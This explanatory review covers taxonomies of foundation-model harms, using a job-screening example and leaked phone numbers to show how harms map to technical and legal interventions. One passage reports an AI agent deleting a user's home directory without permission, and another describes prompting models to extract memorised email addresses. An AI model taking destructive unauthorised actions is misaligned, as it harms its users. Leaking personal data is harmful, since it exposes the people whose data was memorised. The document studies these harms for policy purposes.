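# Using a typology of harms to choose technical and normative interventions for foundation models

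## What is a foundation model, and what counts as a harm from one?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on very broad data and that the developer or others then adapt to many uses. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT; others produce images or video, or predict the structure of proteins. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University chose the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the common base for many more specific products. Official documents often use "general-purpose AI" for much the same thing.

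Foundation models cause or threaten harms as different as biased hiring, fraud and the heavy use of water to cool data centres. Researchers have drawn up schemes for sorting these harms so that governments and firms can decide what to do about them. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into 14 categories and distinguishes whether each falls on individuals, society or the biosphere, the living world and the systems that sustain it. Sorting harms is of little use without knowing where they come from, since a harm can enter at several points in the making of a model and different people control those points.

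Suppose a software firm sells employers a job-screening tool built on a language model. The tool scores each application against the vacancy, and recruiters interview the people with the highest scores. Products like this are common. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites surveys in which 62% of British companies reported using some kind of AI in hiring.

### How a model is made, and who controls each stage

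The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, divides the process into six stages that overlap in practice.

The developer first gathers an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet, then filters out duplicates and some of the harmful material. Data workers, often contractors in other countries, do much of this work by hand, cleaning examples and applying labels that the developer defines. At a later stage, people also rate the model's answers. The data includes whatever people have written online about older programmers or women engineers, unless a filter removes it.

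Pre-training comes next and is the longest and most expensive stage. The developer gives the model text with a piece missing, and the model has to predict the piece. When the prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. After billions or trillions of examples, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet good at following instructions. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can pay that, so a small number of developers control this stage, and some of them rent the computers they use.

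Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and the developer uses those ratings to train the model to produce the kind they prefer. The developer usually does this work, but the software firm in the example could train the model further, say on records of past hiring decisions, and would then share control over how it behaves.

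The fourth stage is integration, in which a firm joins the model to other software. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. For the screening tool, the software firm writes the model's standing instructions, decides which parts of an application the model receives, and designs the screen where recruiters read the scores.

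The fifth stage is release to users, and by then the developer has already made the main choice about it. The developer may keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer that sells access can later correct the model, block some requests or cut off a customer. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and those people can remove the safeguards or run the model where no one monitors it.

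No single party is responsible for monitoring, the last stage. The developer may see requests without knowing who got an interview, and the software firm sees scores. Only the employer sees whom it hired, and it may not know which model produced the ranking.

The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it into a product or service, as the software firm does here. The European Union's AI Act defines "deployer" differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, which would be the employer here. Under the Act, the software firm is a "provider" of the tool, and the company that trained the model is also a provider.

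### Harm, risk and the two kinds of intervention

A harm is a setback to the interests, rights or condition of a person, a group, a society or an ecosystem. If the hiring tool gives a 52-year-old accountant a low score because of her graduation date, she loses an interview even though she was as well qualified as the applicants who got one. If it does the same to most applicants over 45, older workers as a group lose job opportunities, and employers miss out on good accountants. A risk is the possibility of a harm, described by its likelihood and severity. The AI Act defines risk in nearly the same way.

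A risk assessment depends on whose setbacks it counts. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues give the example of a company that discovers racial bias in its applicant-screening software. Policymakers and civil society may worry about rights and equality, while the company is more likely to worry about its reputation and sales. Both are assessing risk, but a measure that removes the company's risk, such as a quiet settlement, can leave the applicants' risk unchanged. An assessment therefore has to start by defining harm and naming the affected party.

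People can respond to a risk in two broad ways. A technical intervention is a change to data, model, software or hardware that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For example, the software firm might remove graduation dates from applications before the model receives them, or the developer might retrain the model on different examples. A normative intervention is a law, standard, contract, professional rule or institution that changes what people and firms must or should do. For example, an employer could refuse to buy any tool without test results for older applicants, or a legislature could make such tests mandatory for everyone.

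The published advice focuses less on engineering than a newcomer might expect. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 recommended measures from 13 frameworks and sorts them into four groups. Only one group consists of technical and security measures. The others cover governance, which accounts for 248 measures, day-to-day operation, and transparency. Some measures are hard to classify as either technical or normative. An audit of the screening tool, for example, is statistical work, but it usually happens because a rule or a customer requires it, and the rule also determines what the auditor has to count.

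The European Commission's *Employment* guidance classifies software that ranks job candidates as high-risk under European law, even when recruiters can override it, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. The duties that follow from this classification will not apply to employment tools until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

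### Observed, demonstrated and projected harm

Claims about harm rest on three kinds of evidence. An observed harm has happened in the world, a demonstrated harm is based on a capability or behaviour that researchers have shown in tests, and a projected harm is a forecast. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), one of the field's first taxonomies, similarly marks each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". In *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, also separates AI incidents, which have led to harm, from AI hazards, which plausibly could. A two-way split groups test results with forecasts, which is a reason to keep three categories.

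Hiring offers an example of each. The best evidence of observed harm concerns an older technology. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers, all of which used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model trained for each position (a small classifier, not a language model) either recommended them or did not. American guidelines treat a gap between groups as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is under four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics passed this test, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But the guidelines require testing each position separately, and 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed for Black applicants. About a quarter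 of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. This happened even though the games did not overtly contain demographic information and the vendor had tried to remove bias from every model. The researchers count a "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is plausible with some 2,400 applications per position, but they did not see the employers' final decisions.

The evidence on language models is of the demonstrated kind. Bone and colleagues asked ten models which of two invented job applicants to call for interview, varying one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They put 121,600 such choices to each model and ran every test on versions from before and after post-training. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely than the base versions to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. For one family,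 whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the researchers traced the age bias to supervised fine-tuning. That step also brought the largest gain in matching applicants' skills to the job, so leaving it out would be a poor remedy. No real person lost an interview, and all ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the size of the effect in commercial products is unknown.

A projected harm would be a labour market in which most employers rely on such models and many older workers cannot get an interview anywhere. Nobody has observed this, and predicting it from the test results requires further assumptions about how many employers buy the tools and how closely recruiters follow the scores.

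These differences affect which measure to choose. With an observed harm, a regulator can compare the figures before and after a change, and the people affected may have a claim to redress. A developer can correct a demonstrated harm before anyone suffers from it and then repeat the test, though Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. A projected harm cannot yet be counted, which favours measures that are easy to reverse or that produce information, such as a duty to report rejection rates by age. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

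The three labels describe how strong the evidence for a harm is, not how severe the harm is. A projected harm may be far worse than an observed one, and a common harm may go unobserved for years because nobody outside a company has the records. Rejected applicants could not have found the pattern at pymetrics themselves. It became known because the vendor agreed to share its data with independent researchers.

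Two research communities study these questions. AI ethics focuses on justice and existing harms, while AI safety focuses on the reliability and control of increasingly capable systems. They share some people and methods but disagree about priorities.

### Why generality makes harm hard to trace

A conventional screening program does one job, and a fault in it affects only its customers, whereas a foundation model underlies products that its developer may never have heard of. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that harms become harder to see and manage as the model becomes hidden beneath "many thousands of extensions". Bommasani and colleagues had already pointed out in 2021 that products adapted from a model inherit its defects, and that it is easier to reason about the effects of a particular system with particular users than about those of a model that people could adapt to any number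 of unforeseen ends.

An inherited fault can harm the same person repeatedly. When employers judge independently, an applicant whom one of them wrongly rejects has a fresh chance with the next. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analyzed an earlier experiment in which 83,000 applications were sent to 108 large American firms, and found that the pattern of repeated rejections was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. In the pymetrics records, however, 4% of people who applied to ten positions received a negative recommendation every time, more than chance would predict. Forty-two of the vendor's models served more than one company, so a rejection at one was automatically a rejection at another. The researchers estimate that an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

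Language models could extend this pattern beyond one vendor's customers. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) warns that if a whole field builds on one or a few foundation models, their quirks could cause failures across the field at once. Buying from different developers gives only partial protection because different models tend to make the same mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, the rate of systemic exclusion, meaning consistent rejection of the same person across firms, rose from 5.6% with base models to 17.3% with post-trained ones. Much of the increased agreement between models probably came from better judgment of qualifications. People at the margin were worse off even though each employer's tool had improved, so an investigator could not point to any single defective product. Age bias also made the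 burden unequal, with exclusion rates ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

Suppose the 52-year-old accountant complains. The employer can say it followed the vendor's scores, the vendor can say the bias was in the model it licensed, and the developer can say it never designed the model for hiring. Each statement may be true. Finding out where the fault arose would require testing the model before and after post-training and then inside the finished tool, as Bone and colleagues partly did. They could do this only because they chose models whose developers publish both versions. Outsiders usually cannot get the base version of a model that they can access only through an API, and Bengio and colleagues report that public knowledge of how developers build and test most advanced models is limited.

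European lawmakers have tried to close this gap by requiring written agreements. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Under a separate provision, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

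## What does the typology of individual, social and biospheric harms say?

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, twelve researchers based mostly at the Alan Turing Institute in London, built their typology from published research about harms rather than from records of the harms. They wanted to show policymakers the full range of what researchers had found, because they believed governments were paying too much attention to hypothetical catastrophes. Their scheme for sorting harms helps a reader follow one harm from a person to a whole society or an ecosystem. Their argument about priorities is weaker because it relies on a count of papers.

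### From 167 papers to 14 categories

The researchers collected papers in two ways. They began with eight broad papers on algorithmic harm that team members already knew, followed up the references in them, and looked for newer work that cited them. This "snowball" search produced 64 papers, the latest from October 2023. They also searched titles and abstracts in five academic databases for work from January 2018 to July 2023, using terms such as "foundation model" or "large language model" together with "risk", "harm" or "ethic". This produced 114 relevant papers, 11 of which were already in the first set, for a total of 167.

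Three researchers then took keywords from each abstract and grouped them. For example, they put "reliance on proprietary software" into a category called lock-in and opacity. The whole team revised the groups into 14 categories. The team also noted whether the harms in each paper affected individuals, society or the biosphere. A paper could count at all three levels and in several categories.

Individual harms damage a person's body, mind, finances, dignity or rights. Social harms affect particular groups, trust and relationships between people, and larger structures such as markets and democratic institutions. Biospheric harms affect ecosystems, animals and the people who live with the environmental damage, such as communities near the mines that supply metals for computer chips.

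Most harms have effects at more than one level. A chatbot that associates Muslims with violence can distress the person using it. If it does so for millions of users, it can also add to hostility towards Muslims who have never used a chatbot.

The table gives the number of papers in each category at each level, with shortened versions of the definitions in the paper's appendix.

| Category | What it covers | Individual | Social | Biospheric |
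|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and societal prejudices | Repeating or amplifying stereotypes and dominant views | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda | Accidental or deliberate spread of false or misleading information | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Unreliable performance | Inaccurate, toxic or unpredictable output, including worse results for some groups or languages | 43 | 40 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on models, and the use of models for fraud, phishing and impersonation | 37 | 27 | 0 |
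| Privacy | Exposure of private or sensitive data | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Systemic social and economic harms | Effects on jobs, inequality, monopoly, poor conditions for data workers | 18 | 24 | 1 |
| Legal and regulatory violations | Breaches of copyright, data protection and consumer law | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Environmental effects and ecological disruption | Damage to ecology and animals | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| Misuse | Military or biological uses, surveillance, violent or harmful content | 13 | 14 | 19 (an error) |
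| Lock-in and opacity | Models that outsiders cannot understand, replicate or modify | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Overdependency | Reliance on AI that damages well-being, safety, judgment or relationships | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Data risks | Poor or toxic datasets, extraction of data, damage to shared online resources | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Value misalignment | Chatbot output that conflicts with the user's norms and values | 2 | 2 | 0 |
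| Extreme or catastrophic risks | "Speculative" far-reaching or irreversible effects on society | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Bias appears in 42.5% of the papers and extreme risk in 1.2%. The biospheric figure for misuse cannot be right, because the appendix lists only 14 different papers under misuse, although it also gives the total as 19. Someone probably copied the figure by mistake from the environmental row directly above, which has the same number. The appendix does not show which of the 14 papers concerned the biosphere, so readers cannot work out the correct figure. If the misuse figure is excluded, nearly all the evidence at the biospheric level comes from the environmental category.

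The sample also double-counts some work, since it includes both *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* and the conference paper that followed it in 2022. Both appear in each of the six largest categories. None of this changes the broad ranking, but small differences between rows mean little.

### Why the level of impact matters

The researchers accept that most of these harms are familiar from older software, but they think the scale and "embeddedness" of foundation models make them worse. The models need huge amounts of data and electricity, and their effects cross national borders. Critics had complained about the carbon footprint of computing for years, for instance, but foundation models made it much harder to ignore. Embeddedness is the researchers' term for the way a model underlies many products without being visible.

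The paper concludes that any response should be "commensurate with the level of impact". Deleting one prejudiced image may satisfy the person who complained about it, but it does little if the same model produces similar images for millions of people and gradually changes how they see a community.

Their clearest example is AI output that ends up in later training data. People post text and images from chatbots and image generators online, developers collect this material with the rest of the web, and the models they train on it may give poorer and less varied output. Engineers call this "model collapse" or "data pollution". Domínguez Hernández and colleagues agree that it needs a technical solution, but they point out that the same material also damages the shared information on which democracies depend. A developer could protect its next model by filtering AI-generated text out of the training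 data, but the web would be just as polluted as before. Checking each level in turn would reveal this remaining harm to the public.

According to its abstract, the paper offers recommendations on using the typology to inform technical and normative interventions, yet the researchers do not match any of the 14 categories with a specific measure. The closest they come is a passing mention of software that tracks a model's carbon emissions, and they write at the end that they "do not prescribe any solutions". A regulator who learns from the table that bias has both individual and social effects still does not know whether to demand retraining, require tests or restrict who may use the model. Other researchers, such as Saeri and colleagues, have had to classify the available measures separately.

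The researchers also object to the common defense that the total benefits of foundation models outweigh the total harms. They argue that many harms are too hard to measure to be added up this way. A slight and barely noticeable harm to the planet may affect billions of people, while a severe and obvious harm may affect only a few.

They also think these calculations tend to leave out power. In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues argued that the benefits of releasing large models, such as translation for neglected languages, outweighed the risk of misuse, though they acknowledged that few organisations could afford to build such models. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reply that this concentration of resources is itself a source of harm, and that the analysis left it out.

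The point about measurement is sound, but it is also a problem for the paper's own proposal, because making a response proportionate to an impact requires some estimate of the impact's size. The point about power shows that one calculation was incomplete. An analyst could answer it by adding the missing harm, so it does not rule out weighing benefits against harms.

### The visibility gap

The researchers use the term "visibility gap" for a mismatch between the harms that scholars have documented and the risks that policymakers discuss. They trace it to 2023, when many prominent figures in AI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They call the evidence for such claims scant and widely disputed, but argue that these fears came to dominate the British government's AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima process, the G7's discussions about rules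 for AI. By contrast, only two papers in their sample dealt with extreme risks. They conclude that speculation has drawn attention away from harms that people, especially in marginalised groups, already suffer.

The paper count gives this conclusion little support. It measures how often researchers wrote about a harm, not how many people suffered from it or how badly. Some harms attract many papers partly because they are easy to study. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for stereotypes, but measuring its effect on wages takes years of data. The researchers say they use the papers "solely as an indicator of the range of concerns", and that a rare topic in their sample may still be important.

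They do not always keep to this. Environmental harm appears in about 11% of the papers, and they take this as a sign that it needs more research. Extreme risk appears in about 1%, and they take that as a sign that policymakers overrate it. Either conclusion may be correct, but a low count cannot justify opposite conclusions.

The search also made it likely that the sample would contain little about catastrophe. A paper about "superintelligence" that did not mention language models or foundation models would not have matched the search terms. The database search ended in July 2023, only eight months after the release of ChatGPT. It also excluded grey literature, meaning reports that governments, companies and other organisations issue outside academic publishing, and much work on AI safety appears in this form. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, does accept grey literature. The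 additions in its *Repository Update* (2025) include a British government paper on advanced AI, written for the 2023 summit, and a risk management framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The 2024 review did accept preprints, the form in which many AI researchers first publish, so the exclusion did not remove all safety research.

The definitions lower the count further. The "extreme" category covers only "speculative" impacts, so a paper about a specific route to disaster is likely to fall under another category. The review places papers on biological misuse and military applications under misuse, and papers on cyberattacks under cybersecurity. "Value misalignment" covers only chatbot answers that clash with a user's values, though safety researchers use the term mainly for the much larger worry that a capable AI system might pursue its own goals against human wishes.

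Finally, the researchers coded academic papers but not policy documents, so their account of what governments discuss rests on examples and other people's commentary. Some of the papers on present harms, including the study that found violent completions when a prompt contained the word "Muslim", report harms demonstrated in laboratory tests rather than observed "real-world consequences".

The review shows that by 2023 scholars had described a wide range of harms and had studied bias most, but it cannot show that concern about catastrophe caused the neglect of other harms. Later researchers have tested that claim directly.

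### Other ways of sorting harms

There is no widely accepted taxonomy of AI's social impacts, according to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) reports that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm do not define the term. The existing schemes sort harms by different principles, and each principle suits a different task. The 2024 typology, for example, classes the case of the 52-year-old accountant whom a hiring tool scores too low as bias, with an individual effect on her and a social effect on older workers. A regulator can learn from this classification who is affected, but not how the harm arose.

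*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, is more helpful for identifying causes. It lists 21 risks in six areas and describes a mechanism for each area. Discrimination arises because a model accurately reproduces the unjust patterns in its training data. Misinformation arises because a model can assign a high probability to a false statement, and malicious use because people set out to do harm. The accountant's case falls under discrimination, which suggests looking at the training data. The DeepMind team warns, though, that the origin of a risk is only a partial guide to the remedy, since a fix at a later stage is sometimes easier. The team also excluded the working conditions of data workers, the supply chains for hardware, and any risk that depends on capabilities several years away.

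Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, look at how a harm reaches people. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on algorithms of all kinds and found five types of harm:

- Representational harms demean, stereotype or erase a group, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" mostly returns pictures of Black women.
- Allocative harms deny people resources or opportunities such as loans, housing or jobs.
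- Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups, as speech recognition often does.
- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people or communities.
- Social system harms increase inequality or destabilise institutions.

The accountant suffers an allocative harm because she loses an opportunity. If the tool scores her low because it treats older people as slow to learn, there is also a representational harm. Such overlaps are normal, and about 80% of the sources described more than one kind of harm. Shelby and colleagues also warn that people who work through any taxonomy of known harms, including theirs, may stop imagining others.

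The MIT AI Risk Repository combines many earlier schemes. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classified them in two ways. One is a causal taxonomy, which records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases.

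Their domain taxonomy sorts the risks by subject into 24 subdomains, which belong to seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The accountant's rejection falls under unfair discrimination in the domain taxonomy. In the causal taxonomy, it counts as a harm that an AI system caused unintentionally after deployment. That description is rather misleading, because people chose the training data and decided to buy the tool. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from humans and AI systems together and that the causal taxonomy simplifies this. They have not yet tested whether people outside the team would classify new risks the same way.

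The average document in the repository covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, which is a good reason not to rely on a single typology. The pattern across the 74 documents also differs from that in the 2024 review. More than three-quarters of them discuss the safety and failures of AI systems, and a similar share discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. The safety domain includes ordinary unreliability and lack of transparency, so the first figure does not mean that most of the documents are about catastrophe. Few mention the welfare of AI systems (3%) or the dangers of many AI systems interacting (7%). These figures again measure attention, and Slattery and colleagues say that the repository does not capture how likely or severe each risk is.

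Only 13% of the risks in the repository arise before deployment, compared with 62% after it. A typology that follows the stages of a model's life can make the early harms easier to see. In *LLM Harms*, Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 200 studies and arranged the harms of language models by stage, starting with those that occur before release, including the use of personal data without consent, carbon emissions and low pay for the people who label data. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) instead distinguishes direct harms, which result from what an AI system produces or does, from "negative externalities", such as the effects of acquiring and using the resources needed to run it. The distinction is useful because testing a model's answers doesn't measure how much water its data centre uses.

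### What incidents, documentation and complaints add

All these typologies depend mainly on what experts have written. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares expert opinion, taken from an earlier version of the MIT repository, with two other sources. The first is about 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. The second is the AI Incident Database, which at the time held 869 cases of harm or failure, mostly drawn from news reports. A language model sorted the developers' statements and the incidents into the repository's seven domains. In a test on risks that people had already classified, its choice of domain matched theirs 83% of the time.

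Only 14% of the model cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained only the site's template text. The risks that developers did describe were mostly bias and toxicity (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%). These domains made up 27% and 24% of the recorded incidents, so the developers' concerns were reasonable but too narrow. Malicious use accounted for 22% of incidents but only 4% of developers' mentions and 17% of researchers'. Most of those incidents involved fraud, scams or the manipulation of particular people, which made up 15% of all incidents. Misinformation was also more common in the incidents (13%) than in the experts' lists (6%).

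This evidence partly supports the 2024 typology, since discrimination and toxicity formed the largest group of both incidents and papers. It also exposes a weakness in the typology, which has no separate category for fraud. The appendix spreads fraud over several headings within cybersecurity, beside technical attacks on models. Fraud, phishing and impersonation account for 16 papers, or about 10% of the sample. A policymaker looking at the main table would not see these papers, and scams need very different remedies from software vulnerabilities.

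Incident records have gaps too. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks in the MIT repository but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues explain that these harms seldom make the news because they develop slowly and are hard to trace to one system. They do not conclude that researchers exaggerate the harms. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues had made a similar point about indirect harms, which may come to light only after years of research.

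Complaints from the public reveal other omissions. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find about 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from the posts rather than from an existing scheme. Their taxonomy fully covered 13 of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems.

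The posts also described harms that the MIT taxonomy does not specify. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay set by algorithms, and employees complained about AI tools their companies had introduced too early. Some people grieved when a company withdrew or changed a chatbot they had treated as a companion. Others had lost control of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. One user's agent deleted their entire home directory. The 2024 typology has no category for an AI system that takes harmful actions without permission, and "unreliable performance" is a poor fit because its definition mainly concerns the content a model generates.

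These figures also warrant caution, because the Reddit posts are more useful for finding new kinds of harm than for measuring how common each kind is. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and a check found that about three in ten of the posts selected by the language model did not concern an AI harm. User frustration was the largest category, at 45% of posts, and much of it was routine complaints about products.

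Biospheric harm barely appears in this source, and none of the 47 subcategories concerns energy, water, mining or wildlife. This is because people post about what happens to them, and a chatbot user cannot notice how much water a distant data centre consumes. Evidence of biospheric harm has to come from direct measurement or company disclosures.

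## How does a category of harm lead to an intervention?

A category of harm is too broad to determine a remedy. "Privacy" covers a chatbot that recites a stranger's phone number, a company that keeps its users' conversations too long, and a thief who steals a training dataset. Each case needs a different measure, taken by a different person.

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) say that taxonomies give practitioners "little to no guidance" on which risks matter for a particular use. They think practitioners should work out the relevant risks from the use itself. A model that sometimes summarises documents wrongly could seriously harm someone who relies on it before signing a contract, but the same error in a summary of a film review would be a minor nuisance.

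An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University advises policymakers to begin with a harm to people and work backwards through everything that contributes to it, including organisations as well as software. It objects to the common practice of finding a worrying capability in a model and then imagining where it might lead.

### From a harm to a measure in six steps

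The case of the 52-year-old accountant and the hiring tool shows how this reasoning works.

1. Name the harm and who bears it. "Age bias" is too vague to act on, but "qualified accountants over 50 lose interviews" is something an employer can check.
2. Trace the causes. The low scores might come from the training data, from post-training, or from the graduation dates that the software firm passes to the model.
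3. Find the points where someone could break the chain. The firm could delete the dates, the developer could retrain the model, and recruiters could read some of the rejected applications.
4. Ask who controls each point, and whether they have the knowledge and the motive to act.
5. Choose a measure by comparing what each would achieve, what it would cost and what harm would remain.
6. Decide in advance what result would show that it worked. Here, the gap in interview rates between equally qualified older and younger applicants should shrink. A fall in complaints would be weaker evidence, because most rejected applicants never learn why they failed.

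The fourth step is hard because the party that controls a point may be the wrong one to decide what happens there. The Knight First Amendment Institute uses a test from the regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who look for independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to act. A developer usually has the capacity and much of the expertise, but it is not independent and does not represent older job applicants. Knowledge also becomes more dispersed as a project goes on, so Piorkowski and colleagues want each risk assigned to the stage at which someone can detect it and to the person who knows that stage best.

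### What the list of available measures contains

For the fifth step, a decision-maker needs candidate measures, and Saeri and colleagues collected 831 from 13 documents. They grouped these into four categories, which they divided into 23 subcategories. The categories are operational processes (295 measures), governance (248), transparency (171), and technical and security measures (101). The other 16 did not fit any category.

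The measures are spread very unevenly within these categories. Testing and auditing has 127 measures and risk management has 125, so these two subcategories make up 30% of the total. Testing can reveal a harm, but someone still has to act on the result. Another 19 measures cover users' rights and means of redress, 11 cover environmental impact, and 9 cover model alignment, meaning technical methods for making a model follow human values and intentions.

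Saeri and colleagues warn that these counts do not show how important a measure is or how many organisations have adopted it. Even so, in an earlier draft they singled out alignment as a worrying gap because it is important for catastrophic risks. The 13 documents mostly address companies that build or deploy the most advanced models, which may explain why they contain relatively little for buyers, regulators or the people affected.

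Seven of the documents explicitly link their measures to risks. One of them, the Generative AI Profile from the American standards agency NIST, supplied 203 measures, more than any other document. Two documents make the link only implicitly, for instance by mentioning a risk in the description of a measure. The other four make no link. They include the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

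The seven documents with explicit links contributed 539 of the 831 measures, or about 65%, but Saeri and colleagues still found many individual measures that did not specify a risk. Those omissions make the list hard to use, since someone trying to reduce misinformation needs different measures from someone worried about a model's dangerous capabilities.

A more serious limitation is that the team did not assess how effective the measures are, what they cost or how they interact. A regulator can use the database to find what organisations recommend, but evidence about what works has to come from studies of particular harms. Researchers have closely studied one such harm, the leaking of phone numbers.

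### How a chatbot comes to give out a private phone number

Between August and October 2026, a man named Fernando received at least eight calls or messages from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies. The chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT had mistakenly given them his number, as Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono*. A software developer in Israel had a similar experience with Gemini, according to Gizmodo (2026).

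In the 2024 typology, such a case could fall under privacy, cybersecurity (which includes "data leakage") or legal violations (which include breaches of data protection law). The cybersecurity label suggests an attacker, but Fernando's callers only wanted a clinic. He gets a stream of unwanted calls, and the callers lose time. A woman whose violent former partner obtains her new number from a chatbot suffers a different and much graver harm. The chatbot's answer is correct in her case, so making it more accurate would not help her.

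The cause can differ too. A chatbot might invent a plausible phone number that happens to belong to somebody, copy one from a web page it has just found, or reproduce one it memorised in training. Gizmodo describes the explanation that the number came from training data as an assumption, and the wrong calls alone don't show which cause was responsible. If the model memorised the number, four things had to happen.

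The first is scraping, in which a developer's software copies web pages in bulk, including some with phone numbers that people posted in an advertisement or a forum years ago. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that these people may never know their data was collected, which limits their ability to consent or opt out.

The same number may also appear on many pages, because websites copy each other's listings, and each duplicate gives the model another chance to learn it. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, reports that when a passage occurred ten times in the training data, models produced it about a thousand times as often as a passage that occurred once.

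A model has memorised a phone number when its weights hold enough information to reproduce it. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured memorisation in Pythia, a family of older research models with public training data. They gave each model up to 80 tokens (words or parts of words) that came just before a piece of personal information in the original document, then checked whether the model's most probable continuation matched that information exactly. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced about 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers, depending on the format. The phone figures are uncertain because the model reproduced only 6 numbers out of 142.

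The final link is extraction, when a user's prompt makes the model output the number, whether or not the user intends it. Prompts that repeat text from the training data recover more personal information than prompts that contain only a person's name, according to earlier work cited in *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), but an ordinary stalker is more likely to use only a name. Some extraction requires almost no knowledge. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) sent the older model GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data.

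The researchers had to check each address against the training data, because a model will almost always write something that looks like an email address when prompted for one. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, because their training data is secret.

### Removing phone numbers and duplicates

A developer can intervene early by deleting phone numbers before training, and Subramani and colleagues urge developers to filter personal information aggressively. Their results show why this is difficult. They ran an improved detector for American and Canadian numbers over the Pile, the dataset behind Pythia. In the more common format, without the country code, it flagged about 1.28 million strings, but they estimate that only 278,000 of these were phone numbers. The others included part numbers and constants from computer code. One common constant, 2147483647, resembles a phone number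 because it has ten digits and begins with the area code for Dallas.

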